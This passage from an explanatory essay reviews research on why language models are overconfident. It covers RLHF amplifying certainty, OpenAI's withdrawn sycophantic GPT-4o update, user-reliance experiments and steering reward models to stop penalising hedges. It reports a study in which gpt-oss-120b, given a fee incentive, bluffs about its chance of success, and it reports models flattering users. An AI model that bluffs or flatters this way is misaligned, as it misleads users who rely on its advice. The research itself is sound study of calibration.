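Xie and colleagues attribute the difference to what each method optimizes. A model trained to imitate does best by matching how often each answer occurs in its training data, so if 70% of similar cases have the answer "yes", it should give "yes" a probability of 70%. A model trained on rewards does best by producing the rewarded answer as often as it can, so even a slight advantage in reward pushes that answer's probability towards 100%.

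Their results support part of this. Supervised training nearly removed the calibration error, and the other two methods left most of it in place. But neither of those two made calibration worse, so the experiment doesn't show that reinforcement learning creates overconfidence. Xie and colleagues attribute the small improvements in calibration to the gains in accuracy.

The reinforcement-learning version was also underconfident on some general-knowledge questions. In one group of answers, its average confidence was 1%, but 44% of the answers were right. In the next group, its average confidence was 96%, but only 67% were right. Training had pushed its confidence towards the two ends of the scale, much as pairwise choices between advisors would. Its accuracy on these questions barely changed, rising from 54.2% to 54.4%. A model can apply a way of answering to new questions more easily than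 it can learn new facts.

### Higher approval without more correct answers

Xie and colleagues' experiment used no human raters. A 2024 study by Wen and colleagues did, and it found that after RLHF people approved of a model's answers more often, although the answers were not correct more often. The amplification formula predicts this result when judges can't fully check an answer, because training then reinforces whatever else earns their approval.

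Users' ratings seem to have had a similar effect on a much larger scale at OpenAI. In late April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become excessively flattering. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believed that its changes had together weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check, and acknowledged that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

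The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the other results. Users' approval was part of both the training signal and the test of whether the training had worked, so the test was poorly suited to catching the problem.

The case involves flattery, not stated confidence. OpenAI also changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much the clicks contributed. But the case shows that a developer with far more data than any academic study can train on people's approval and end up with a model it doesn't want.

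### Overconfidence without human raters

Tests that mark answers as simply right or wrong also push models towards confident answers, according to *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025). Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI. They asked one model for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. Plausible falsehoods like these, stated as fact, are called hallucinations.

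On a test that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", guessing can only raise the score. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being right on each of 100 questions. If it guesses, it gets about 30 points and makes about 70 false statements. If it answers "I don't know" every time, it gets no points. Kalai and colleagues argue that most of the influential tests of AI models are scored like this, so developers who compete on them end up with models that guess.

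They also argue that the errors begin earlier, when the model learns to predict text. A model can't work out some facts, such as birthdays, from patterns. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect a model at this stage to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes. Developers could later train the model to admit ignorance, but the usual tests give them little reason to.

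Right-or-wrong marking discourages a model from declining to answer but not from hedging, because "I'm not sure, but I think it's Nouakchott" earns the same point on a test as "It's Nouakchott". A rater who dislikes hedges discourages both declining and hedging. Kalai and colleagues' theory is therefore a better explanation of why models guess than of why they guess in a firm tone.

Some experiments have found that rewarding correct answers can also produce overconfidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) compared several rewards in small Qwen and Gemma models, and the models rewarded only for correctness were the most overconfident. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026), reinforcement learning made models about 3% more accurate on average than supervised training did,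 but it left most of their confidence values near 100%, almost exactly where they had been.

A simple calculation shows why rewarding correctness might make a model overconfident. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time. Any probability it shifts from wrong answers to the right one raises its expected reward, so that reward is highest when it gives the right answer every time. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) presents a formal version of this argument and describes overconfidence as a structural consequence of training on right-or-wrong rewards. The resulting certainty is justified on the training questions, but it does harm if it carries over to new questions, where the model may be wrong.

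It is also hard to use rewards to teach a model to express doubt if it rarely does so already. In the amplification formula, the new probability is a multiple of the old one, so a reply that starts with almost no probability needs an enormous reward to become common. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports this problem in models' stated confidence, which stayed at the same few values throughout reinforcement learning because the models seldom tried others and so seldom received feedback on them. A model that begins by saying "95%" to nearly everything may keep doing so even when the reward would favour "60%".

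The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on when researchers measure confidence. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, trained versions of the same Qwen model on mathematics problems and recorded their internal confidence before and after they worked through each problem. Using the confidence recorded beforehand, they checked how often a model was more confident about a problem it would solve than about one it wouldn't. Guessing would give 50%. The starting model scored 59%, but the version trained by reinforcement learning scored 32%, so it tended to be more confident about the problems it would fail.

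After reinforcement learning, the model's confidence helped identify correct answers. Li and colleagues had the model solve each problem many times and took the most common answer, which was right 57.4% of the time on average. When they counted only the most confident tenth of the solutions, accuracy rose to 62.8%. The same filter hardly helped the starting model. Reinforcement learning had not simply inflated this model's confidence everywhere, and a test at only one point in training would have been misleading.

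Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that the layout of a conversation can also make models overconfident. They showed models a question with a proposed answer and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. The answer appeared either as the model's own earlier reply or as part of the user's message. Models were more confident in the same answer when it appeared as their own, by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points depending on how the researchers asked for the confidence. In the larger Llama model, though, the difference was as small as 1.5 points with one method. Raters may have contributed to this effect, since they help to train the assistant's side of conversations, but the experiment didn't test its cause.

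### Whether raters are the main cause

In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling argues that overconfidence is a structural result of RLHF. Raters penalise answers that admit doubt, reward models learn to do the same, and AI models come to speak with unfounded authority. The essay compares these AI models to the bullshitter described by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who, unlike a liar, doesn't care whether what he says is true. DeVilling means the comparison to describe how the system works, and doesn't claim that a model has intentions.

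The essay supports this with transcripts and other people's research, not an experiment of its own. In one transcript, a model gives the exact time in Tokyo and admits that it has no access to a clock only when the user objects. A model might also do this because right-or-wrong tests taught it to guess, or because people in its training text usually give the time when asked. DeVilling also cites a study in which evaluators preferred a chatbot's answers to patients' questions over doctors' answers. That study didn't separately check whether the answers were accurate, as DeVilling notes, so it can't show that the evaluators chose confidence over accuracy.

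Some of the essay's claims go further than the evidence on raters. Raters do penalise hedges, but in Zhou and colleagues' data they also slightly preferred plain statements to emphatic ones, so they weren't simply rewarding certainty. DeVilling's claim that the preference signal doesn't encode truth at all is also too strong. Raters can sometimes tell when an answer is wrong, and InstructGPT made things up about half as often as GPT-3 on tasks where raters could check the answers. Kalai and colleagues also cite evidence that RLHF reduces some falsehoods, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

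Studies of right-or-wrong rewards suggest that training without raters doesn't produce much less overconfidence, which is evidence against raters being the main cause. But these studies mostly measured internal probabilities or confidence scores, which users of everyday advice mostly don't see. There is stronger evidence that raters caused overconfident wording in ordinary answers, because GPT-3 switched from hedges to strengtheners at the stage where training on rater preferences began. The amplification formula also explains how a slight preference could have had such a large effect.

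Raters' preferences are therefore a plausible cause of the missing hedges and one of several causes of overconfidence in general. To isolate their effect, a developer would need to train the same starting model twice, on preference data that differed only in how often hedged answers won, then compare the two models' wording and accuracy. Leng and colleagues came closest to this, but with confidence scores in place of hedges.

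### How confident recent models are

The models people used in 2023 are a poor guide to today's, and two studies from autumn 2026 tested newer ones. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave leading models from six companies 41 questions about invented financial documents. Each model answered every question three times and stated its confidence from 0 to 100. In one condition it received only the documents it needed, and in the other it had to find them among many irrelevant ones.

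When given only the relevant documents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol put its confidence at 90 or more for every answer. It averaged 98.5 and was right 83% of the time, so it closely resembled Advisor B but was more accurate. Anthropic's Fable 5 averaged about 92 and was right 89% of the time. When the models had to search for the evidence, both became less accurate, but only Fable 5 became noticeably less confident. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged about 98 and was right 79% of the time, while Fable 5 averaged about 88 and was right about 81% of the time on the answers for which it stated a confidence.

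The exact gaps are uncertain. Sánchez ran the study alone, for a company that works on this kind of auditing, and the grading program rejected some correct answers because of how they wrote a date or an amount of money. These errors make every model look more overconfident than it is. In the harder condition, the six models stated a confidence of 80 or more for 72% of their wrong answers under the original grading, and for about 50% after provisional corrections. The models also had to answer every question, so the study can't show whether they would have declined if they could.

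*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) tested six models on a task where nobody should be very sure. The models read three short handwritten answers to "What is happiness? Are you happy?" and matched them to writers aged 17, 28 and 45. The youngest writer's answer was the most formal, so the obvious guess was wrong. Random matching would get a third of the labels right on average. The last column of the table, which also covers some further versions of the task, shows whether a model was more confident when it was right, where 1 is a perfect relationship and 0 is none.

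| Model | Average stated confidence | Accuracy | Correlation between confidence and being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 67% | 94% | 0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87% | 76% | −0.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64% | 63% | −0.02 |
| Grok 4.5 | 73% | 35% | −0.21 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 86% | 25% | −0.27 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 88% | 23% | 0.02 |

GPT-5.6 Sol looks almost perfectly calibrated on average here, though it was the more overconfident of the two models on Sánchez's financial questions. The same model can evidently be well calibrated on one task and badly calibrated on another. It was also no more confident when it was right than when it was wrong. Like Advisor A, it gave the listener a fair idea of its overall accuracy but no help in finding the mistakes. Fable 5 was underconfident, but it was the only model whose confidence was reliably, if only slightly, higher when it was right.

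The study used three texts chosen to mislead, so it can't show how often any of these models is overconfident in general. Lee presents it as a demonstration that the problem can occur. The confidence of OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 2024, exceeded its accuracy by 60 points, compared with one point for the company's GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol also declined to guess in 15 sessions, sometimes explaining that nobody can reliably infer a writer's age from an anonymous sample, while GPT-4o never declined. Lee thinks this may reflect a deliberate change in training. But DeepSeek V4, also a recent model, was the most confident and least accurate of the six.

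## What this predicts for AI advisors and their users

An overconfident advisor does harm only when somebody acts on its advice, so the amount of harm depends on how users interpret its tone and whether they later find out it was wrong. Experiments on both points let us predict which kinds of AI advice will be most overconfident and say what evidence would refute those predictions.

### How users read an AI advisor's tone

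Zhou and colleagues, who found that raters choose hedged answers slightly less often, also tested how users respond to hedges. In an online game, 25 people saw 106 hard questions about capital cities, each with the opening words of a reply from an AI assistant called Marvin, such as "I'm certain it's" or "Perhaps it's". For each question, they chose whether to rely on Marvin or look up the answer later, without ever seeing Marvin's answers.

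Participants relied on Marvin nearly 90% of the time both when it sounded certain and when it used plain openings such as "The answer is". When it hedged, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time. Users therefore seem to assume that an advisor who expresses no doubt has none. Raters slightly prefer plain statements to emphatic ones, but this may not make training on their choices much less risky. If users take both as certainty, a model that has merely stopped hedging misleads them about as much as one that says "I'm 100% certain".

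Three more groups of 25 people then played 50 rounds each and learned after every round whether they had chosen well. They gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer, and got nothing for looking the answer up. In one group, Marvin always sounded certain when it was right and unsure when it was wrong, and participants chose well 97% of the time. In the other two, Marvin's tone was misleading in five of the first 20 rounds and always matched its accuracy after that.

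| Marvin's misleading answers in rounds 1–20 | Good choices, rounds 1–20 | Good choices, rounds 21–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Certain about five wrong answers | 76% | 86% |
| Unsure about five right answers | 66% | 98% |

In either group, someone who always followed Marvin's tone would have made the right choice in 75% of the first 20 rounds and all of the last 30. Participants went back to following the tone after needless hedges, but not fully after false certainty. Those who had seen false certainty also relied on 9% of hedged answers, compared with 3% in the original group, although every hedged answer they saw was wrong. The five overconfident answers had apparently made them take Marvin's doubts less seriously too.

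Their caution was reasonable, since they couldn't know that the misleading answers had stopped, but they lost points because of it. The groups were small, and Zhou and colleagues dropped the lowest-scoring fifth of participants to filter out careless ones, so the exact percentages matter less than the difference between the two kinds of mistake.

### What explanations and warnings add

In practice, an AI advisor's answer usually comes with an explanation, which could help users judge it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had 301 people read explanations by GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o and estimate the probability that each answer was right. On multiple-choice questions, people mostly overestimated the models' accuracy.

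People were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. With the models' normal explanations, they gave a right answer a higher estimate than a wrong one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal probabilities ranked the right answer higher 75% to 78% of the time, so the explanations left out information the models had about which answers to doubt.

Steyvers and colleagues then had the models write explanations worded as "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", at three lengths, from a bare verdict of about nine words to about 115 words at most. People's estimates rose with both the certainty of the wording and the length, but the extra words did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

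In cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people estimated the model's accuracy much better, but their own answers to the questions did not become much more accurate. Most participants knew little about the subjects, and when they overrode the model they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right 39% of the time. Knowing when to doubt an advisor therefore helps only if the user has a better alternative.

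On hard questions, users may even find wrong answers more convincing than right ones. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people who saw an AI answer with no explanation or sources agreed with it 78% of the time when it was wrong and 67% when it was right, and they spent less time on the wrong answers. The researchers deliberately chose questions that most people get wrong, so this result probably doesn't hold for everyday questions, but it may well hold for questions with a tempting wrong answer, where users most need help.

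Doubt about a particular answer helps users more than a general warning does. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) reports an experiment in which 500 people looked for health information. Warnings about the risks of language models lowered their trust but left them no more confident about when to rely on a model. In the puzzle experiment of *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration*, hedges placed exactly on the AI worker's mistakes cut the share of those mistakes that people accepted from 59% to 34%, and had no significant effect on how often people accepted correct placements.

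When the worker instead hedged according to its own measure of uncertainty, it failed to hedge on some mistakes, and people accepted those slightly more often than before (62%, up from 56%). The change is small and comes from an exploratory group, but it makes sense, because once an advisor sometimes hedges, users can take an unhedged answer to be safe.

Whether users learn from experience depends on feedback. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people answer 30 reasoning questions and discuss five of them with an AI assistant. The researchers instructed the assistant to argue for the right answer always, half the time or never, and measured how much people trusted it after four conversations. When people saw the correct answer after each conversation, they took advice 67% of the time from an assistant that had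 always been right and 21% of the time from one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the assistant's record made no reliable difference.

People tended to start with a lot of trust in the good assistant and withdrew it when they saw mistakes. In another of the experiments, people took advice from an AI system more often than from a human (83% compared with 65%). Users seem to trust an AI advisor from the start and lose that trust only through feedback.

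### An advisor that earns a fee when people rely on it

Users' habits give an AI advisor, or its developer, a reason to exaggerate. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) analysed this with a simple model in which an AI agent earns a fee for every task a user gives it, whether or not it succeeds.

In the numerical version, a completed task is worth 1 to the user. She can do it herself with effort worth 0.5, or pay the agent 0.1. The agent succeeds on 85% of easy tasks and 15% of hard ones. It can tell whether a task is easy or hard, but the user sees only its claimed success rate, "85%" or "15%". On average, delegating an easy task is worth 0.85 − 0.1 = 0.75 to her and delegating a hard one is worth 0.05, while doing either herself is worth 0.5. She learns how well the agent does only if she delegates.

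Honest reporting by every agent cannot last in this game. If every agent is honest and the user knows it, she delegates when she hears "85%" and does the task herself when she hears "15%". An agent with a hard task can then claim 85% and collect the fee. It will probably fail, but honest agents also fail on 15% of easy tasks, so a user who believes every claim will attribute the failure to bad luck. The agent loses no trust by lying, so a fee-seeking agent will lie. Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting is not an equilibrium in either round of a two-round game, meaning that if everyone is honest, someone can gain by changing.

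A user can keep delegating even after agents start to bluff. Suppose half of the agents are honest, the other half always claim 85%, and half of 100 tasks are easy. The table compares this case with one where all agents are honest.

| | All agents honest | Half always claim 85% |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks on which the user hears "85%" | 50 | 75 |
| Share of those that succeed | 85% | 62% |
| Total value to the user | 62.5 | 51.25 |
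| Gain over doing everything herself (50) | 12.5 | 1.25 |

The user still does slightly better by delegating when she hears "85%", so she has no reason to stop, but she gets only a tenth of the benefit she used to get from the agent.

Concern for its reputation gives the agent some reason for restraint. If one failure would lose the user's trust, a bluff on a hard task earns this round's fee and has an 85% chance of losing the next one. Bluffing every time then pays if

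w > 0.85 × (1 − w)

where w is the weight the agent puts on the present fee. That is true when w is above about 46%. A more patient agent still bluffs some of the time, because if no agent ever bluffed, the user would again blame every failure on bad luck.

Training on preference comparisons resembles the last round of this game. The rater's choice determines the reward before anyone sees an outcome, and no later reward is at stake. If the user trusts the agent enough to delegate on a confident claim, the theory predicts that every fee-seeking agent will make one in the last round.

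Arghal and colleagues also had a language model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, play the agent. They gave it its true chance of success, so overstating that chance could not be an honest mistake. It claimed an 85% chance on 56% of the tasks where its true chance was 15%, and almost never understated its chance on easy tasks. It bluffed less than the theory predicts, apparently because it overestimated how suspicious users would be.

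When the model estimated its own chances on mathematics questions outside the game, it was already overconfident, with an average confidence of 82% and an accuracy of 73%. The game's incentives doubled this gap. They also made its confidence less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones, because the difference in average confidence between the two fell from 29 to 14 percentage points.

The researchers calculate that a trusting user would lose 68% of the benefit of delegation because of the model's bluffing in the first experiment. Even if she knew exactly how the model bluffed, 71% of that loss would remain, because she still couldn't tell whether an "85%" referred to an easy task or a hard one.

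These results show what one model did when it had an incentive to exaggerate, but not whether the assistants people use have one. The instructions told the model to maximise its fees and explained that a "strategic" agent's claims need not match the truth. The users were calculations rather than people. Arghal and colleagues argue that a developer could unintentionally create such an incentive, for example by training on human feedback, but their experiment didn't involve any training.

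### Which advice should be most overconfident

If ratings reward confidence on every subject, AI advisors should be most overconfident on subjects where other feedback corrects them least. Feedback corrects overconfidence when people see outcomes soon and can trace them to the advice. Overconfidence should therefore be weakest in advice that people can check at once, such as computer code, and worst in advice on strategy, policy and negotiation.

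The confidence game shows roughly how much unnoticed mistakes could matter. Suppose the user notices only some of the agent's failures, and the agent is penalized only for those. If she notices half, a bluff is half as likely to be penalized, and bluffing every time is the better strategy for any agent that puts more than 30% of its weight on the present fee, down from 46% when she notices every failure. If she notices one failure in ten, the threshold falls to 8%. The table applies the same idea to different kinds of advice, and its last column is a prediction, not a measurement.

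| Kind of advice | When the outcome is known | What can hide a mistake | Predicted overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Seconds to weeks | Cases that nobody tested | Lowest |
| Tax rules, medicines | Today, if the user looks it up | Few users look it up | Moderate |
| Investments | Months to years | Luck in the market | High |
| Negotiation | Often never | Nobody sees the deal another offer would have won | Highest |
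| Business strategy, public policy | Years | Many other causes | Highest |

Jones and colleagues found that people needed feedback to tell a reliable assistant from an unreliable one, which supports part of this prediction. But they studied users, and the prediction is about AI systems. The prediction also assumes that developers learn of users' disappointment and change the next model in response, which is more likely when a program crashes than when a strategy fails without obvious signs.

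An AI system can be poorly calibrated even on tasks whose results can be checked. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that AI agents consistently stated more confidence than their success rate justified under all three methods it compared. Rewards for right answers can also produce overconfidence. But gpt-oss-120b was overconfident on mathematics questions, which are easy to mark, even before it had any incentive to bluff. The prediction is only that code advice will be less overconfident than strategy advice, and that users will find mistakes in code advice sooner.

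Models would probably be overconfident about strategy questions even if people had never rated their answers, because those questions are often hard. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models stated 88% confidence on average but were right 79% of the time, and that this gap grew as questions got harder, as it does in people.

A fair test would compare two sets of forecasting questions on which a model is equally accurate, one with answers due in days and the other in years. The model should be more overconfident on the long-term questions, both in its ordinary wording and in any percentage it gives on request. If it is equally overconfident on both sets, the prediction is wrong.

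### Tone should improve faster than judgment

A developer can collect same-day ratings of how a model's advice reads, but learning whether its advice on a merger was good takes years and yields only one result. When results take that long, training will probably improve how advice sounds before it improves the advice itself. Style also carries over to new subjects more easily than knowledge does.

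Wen and colleagues' finding that approval can rise after RLHF without more correct answers fits this prediction. Giving a model more time to think may not fix the problem either. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) cites a study in which longer reasoning made models more overconfident, because their accuracy fell sharply while their confidence stayed high.

Asking the advisor to check its own answer is also unreliable. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found cases where a model assigned a wrong answer almost no chance of being right when it was presented as the user's, but up to a 60% chance when it was presented as the model's own.

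Lee's test with handwritten answers is evidence on the other side. GPT-5.6 Sol was far better calibrated than the older GPT-4o and sometimes declined to guess, so developers can improve a model's judgment about uncertainty too. Researchers could settle the matter by giving successive models the same questions about future events, having people rate the answers before the outcomes are known, and scoring the forecasts later. If ratings rise only when forecast scores do, the models' tone isn't improving faster than their judgment.

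### Competition for users

In Radzevick and Moore's experiments, human advisors exaggerated their confidence more when they had rivals, so AI developers may face similar pressure. Sites where users vote between two anonymous models closely resemble those experiments, since the voter compares advisors side by side and rarely learns which one was right. The confidence game includes only one agent, so it doesn't test the effect of competition.

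Competition might reward flattery as well as certainty. In Jones and colleagues' conversations, flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success. A developer who wants to win votes could find an agreeable model more profitable than an overconfident one, and an agreeable model may back down too easily.

Professional customers could instead reward calibration. A law firm or an investment fund that loses money on bad advice has a reason to pay for advice it can check, with sources, dated predictions and a record of how earlier predictions turned out. Such customers also ask many similar questions, so they could track an advisor's accuracy in a way no individual user could. If enough revenue came from them, calibration would help a developer compete.

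This argument about incentives depends on customers using the checks they ask for. Participants in Sah and colleagues' experiment seldom paid even a small price to find out whether an advisor had been right. Employers may do better, especially if they assign someone to keep the record. The prediction that competition adds pressure would be wrong if models became no more overconfident after their developers began training on head-to-head votes, or if consumer assistants proved as well calibrated as similar models tuned for professionals.

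### Numbers should survive training better than "I'm not sure"

Listeners rate an advisor lower for saying "I'm not sure" but accept a probability or a range, at least for events they think nobody could be certain about. If raters react to AI answers the same way, training should remove vague hedges and mostly keep probabilities and ranges. Under the amplification formula, even a slight dislike of hedges can remove most of them, but if raters are indifferent between a plain answer and one with a percentage, percentages stay as common as they were before training.

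The evidence that people accept percentages more readily than verbal hedges comes almost entirely from studies of human advisors. The tests of raters and reward models used verbal hedges, as did Steyvers and colleagues. A reward model might treat "a 70% chance" as another sign of doubt, and models that seldom give numbers unprompted wouldn't start just because raters don't mind them. Researchers could check by having raters and reward models score the same claim as a flat statement, with "I'm not entirely sure", and with an honest percentage. If the percentage loses to the flat statement as often as the hedge does, the prediction is wrong.

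Even if a model trained on these preferences still gives numerical forecasts, the numbers may be overconfident. The model could say 90% where 70% is right, or narrow a range from "30 to 60" to "43 to 47". Raters who prefer bold probabilities would reward this, and they couldn't detect the problem from a single answer.

### Two assessments of a treaty

Suppose an official must advise her government on whether a treaty partner will keep its promise to cut its missile stockpile within three years. She asks two AI systems. One replies, "The partner will comply. It needs the trade concessions." The other replies, "There is about a 70% chance that it will comply. If it admits the first inspectors next year, I would raise that to 80%. If it refuses them, I would lower my estimate to 30%."

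The second reply's estimates of 80% and 30% average to 70% only if there is an 80% chance that the partner admits the inspectors, because 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 30% = 70%. The official can check this implied forecast after one year instead of three.

Suppose a breach would cost her government 100 if it is unprepared, and a contingency plan costs 25 and prevents the entire loss. Suppose also that the second system is well calibrated, so the true chance of compliance is 70%, and that she can buy the plan now or in a year for the same price.

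| What the advisor says | What the official does | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| "It will comply" | Nothing | 30 |
| "90% chance" | Nothing, since 10% of 100 is less than 25 | 30 |
| "70% chance" | Buys the plan now, since 30% of 100 is more than 25 | 25 |
| "70% chance", and how inspections would change it | Waits, and buys the plan only if the partner refuses inspectors | 21 |

The last figure is an average over two possible outcomes next year. There is a 20% chance that the partner refuses inspectors, in which case she loses 25, and an 80% chance that it admits them, in which case she accepts a 20% risk of losing 100. The average loss is 0.2 × 25 + 0.8 × 20 = 21. Of the 9 points saved compared with the flat reply, 5 come from the honest 70% and 4 from the reasons that would change the forecast, which a comparison of tone would leave out.

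She won't necessarily prefer the flat reply when she reads the two. People accept probabilities for uncertain events, and the second reply is longer, and longer explanations were more convincing in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments. She may prefer the flat one if she thinks a well-informed analyst would know what the partner intends. A third reply that gives the same kind of reasons as the second but starts from 90% is a greater danger. It looks as careful as the second and sounds better informed, but it leaves her as unprepared as the flat reply does.

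There is a 70% chance that the partner will have complied three years later. If so, the flat reply will look right and the 70% reply will look timid, although the flat reply was worse advice. If she bought the plan, the outcome will be even harder to interpret, because the partner may have complied after seeing that cheating wouldn't benefit it. By then, if she clicked thumbs-up on the day she read the replies, the developer could have trained several newer models on that click.

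The official can improve the signal by asking both systems for forecasts that can be checked within a year and keeping the answers. She can learn little from one inspection, but with a few dozen such forecasts she could see whether events an advisor calls 90% likely happen about 90% of the time.

### When a less accurate confidence level helps

The treaty example assumes that the most accurate probability is the best one to give a user. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) reports an exception. In the experiment, 300 novices estimated the probability that white blood cells in photographs were of a type associated with cancer. They first practised with the correct answers, then saw an AI system's prediction after each estimate, and finally took a test without help.

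The AI system was right about 94% of the time, and the researchers showed its predictions to three groups in different forms. One group saw its original probabilities, which were too cautious given its accuracy. Another saw corrected probabilities that matched its accuracy, so most were close to 0% or 100%. The third saw only its verdict on each cell.

Only the group that saw the overcautious probabilities became better calibrated. Its average calibration error (0 is perfect) fell from 0.063 to 0.041, while the other groups' errors hardly changed. All three groups improved their accuracy by about three percentage points, from roughly 70%. The participants began much too sure of themselves, and the overcautious display seems to have taught them to be less sure in general, but they did not learn which cells deserved more doubt.

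This is evidence against always showing users the best-calibrated number if the aim is to teach them. It doesn't support overconfident advice, because the display that helped was underconfident. If people copy an advisor's general level of certainty, an overconfident advisor should worsen their calibration. The paper cites earlier work by Li and colleagues in which people's confidence drifted towards an AI system's, and most of those who began overconfident became less well calibrated.

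Another study that the paper cites offers a stronger argument for exaggeration. People made more accurate decisions when the AI system's advice was more extreme, because they trusted it more. Users who ignore a good advisor too often may therefore benefit from more extreme advice. Arghal and colleagues calculate that, when at least about three quarters of agents are able, a user who believes their inflated claims does better than a suspicious one who underrates them. But to justify exaggeration this way, a developer would have to know that the advisor is good and that its users trust it too little, and in Jones and colleagues' experiments people started out trusting AI advisors a great deal.

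## Training signals that reward calibrated advice

Developers can keep human preference as the training signal and try to remove its bias by asking raters better questions or correcting the reward model. They can also train the model on a score for its stated confidence. This has worked well in experiments, but only where the right answers are known.

### Better questions for raters

The easiest remedy is to tell raters what to look for. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh weakened the effect of rhyme by warning people about it, so instructions can help. But Hosking and colleagues' raters missed most of the errors in assertive answers even though they were told to check facts online, perhaps because they spent only a few minutes on each pair.

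A developer can also ask raters separately whether an answer is correct, whether it is useful and whether its tone fits the evidence, then decide how much each should count. Raters may not judge these qualities independently, because Hosking and colleagues' raters marked answers as less accurate merely for being off the subject. It might work better to have software remove the wording about certainty before raters see the answers. "I'm certain it's Nouakchott" and "I'm not sure, but I think it's Nouakchott" would both become "Nouakchott", so the tone couldn't affect the rater's verdict. Researchers could test this by having one group rate answers with that wording and another rate them without it, then comparing how many real errors each group reports.

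Showing raters a reference answer makes correctness easier to judge, but it doesn't help if they still choose between two answers. Advisor B, who always claims 99%, beats Advisor A, who always claims 70%, in seven comparisons out of ten even when the rater knows the truth. The developer needs raters to judge whether each answer is correct, and can then score its confidence with a formula. If a right answer earns one point and the developer subtracts the Brier score, A averages 0.70 − 0.21 = 0.49 and B averages 0.70 − 0.294 = 0.41, so the honest advisor scores higher.

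This has raters check facts, so it suits only questions that have a right answer. A developer training a model to write condolence letters still needs to know which letter people prefer.

### Removing the penalty for hedging from a reward model

If raters' choices have already taught a reward model to penalise hedges, a developer can try to remove the penalty afterwards. Fein and colleagues did this by altering the reward model's internal calculations. Just before a reward model produces its score, it represents the question and answer as a long list of numbers, called an activation. The researchers collected activations for hundreds of answers worded in two ways, "The answer is" and "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". The difference between the two averages gives a direction that stands for hedging:

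p = average activation of hedged answers − average activation of direct answers, rescaled to length 1

They then subtracted from each new activation h the part that points in this direction:

new h = h − α (p · h) p

Here p · h measures how far h points towards hedging, and α sets how much of that component to remove, with α = 1 removing all of it.

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, and the first represents hedging. A hedged answer has the activation (3, 4), and the direct version of the same answer has (0, 4). If the reward model's score is the second number minus twice the first, the hedged answer scores −2 and the direct one scores 4. Removing the hedging direction changes (3, 4) to (0, 4), so both answers score 4. Real activations have a thousand numbers or more, and hedging is rarely represented by just one of them, but the same arithmetic applies.

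The table shows the effect on the five reward models. The middle columns give the accuracy each model lost when the correct answer included the hedge. The last two columns give how often each model scored a hedged wrong answer above a direct wrong one on mathematics questions. A good reward model would always score the hedged one higher.

| Reward model | Accuracy lost, before | Accuracy lost, after | Hedged wrong answer scored higher, before | Hedged wrong answer scored higher, after |
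|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant (older) | 9.4 points | −3.6 points | 26.7% | 46.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 points | −1.5 points | 1.8% | 52.1% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 points | 1.8 points | 3.3% | 65.8% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 points | 0.5 points | 5.6% | 57.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 points | 0.8 points | 0.7% | 60.2% |

The penalty almost vanished, but the results in the last column are closer to chance than to good judgment. The correction did make the reward models' scoring of doubt depend somewhat on whether they could pick out the correct answer. Fein and colleagues compared direct and hedged versions of correct answers, separating the questions where the reward model could pick out the correct answer from those where it couldn't. Averaged over the four sets of questions, Skywork-Llama-8B originally scored the direct version higher 98% of the time on questions it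 could judge and 94% on questions it couldn't. After the correction, the figures were 65% and 39%.

The correction hardly reduced general performance. On RewardBench2, a broad test of reward models, average accuracy was 70.1% both before and after it. In their formal test, the researchers accepted any loss under five points, which is lenient because only about five points separate the top five models on that leaderboard. But none of the four newer models changed by more than 0.6 points.

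The correction also changed how a reward model scored answers to ordinary requests. In 257 cases it changed which of two RewardBench2 answers scored higher, and GPT-5.1, acting as judge, rated the newly preferred answers as more uncertain (3.3 out of 10, compared with 2.4). This shows that the method detects doubt in other wordings, but not whether the doubt was justified.

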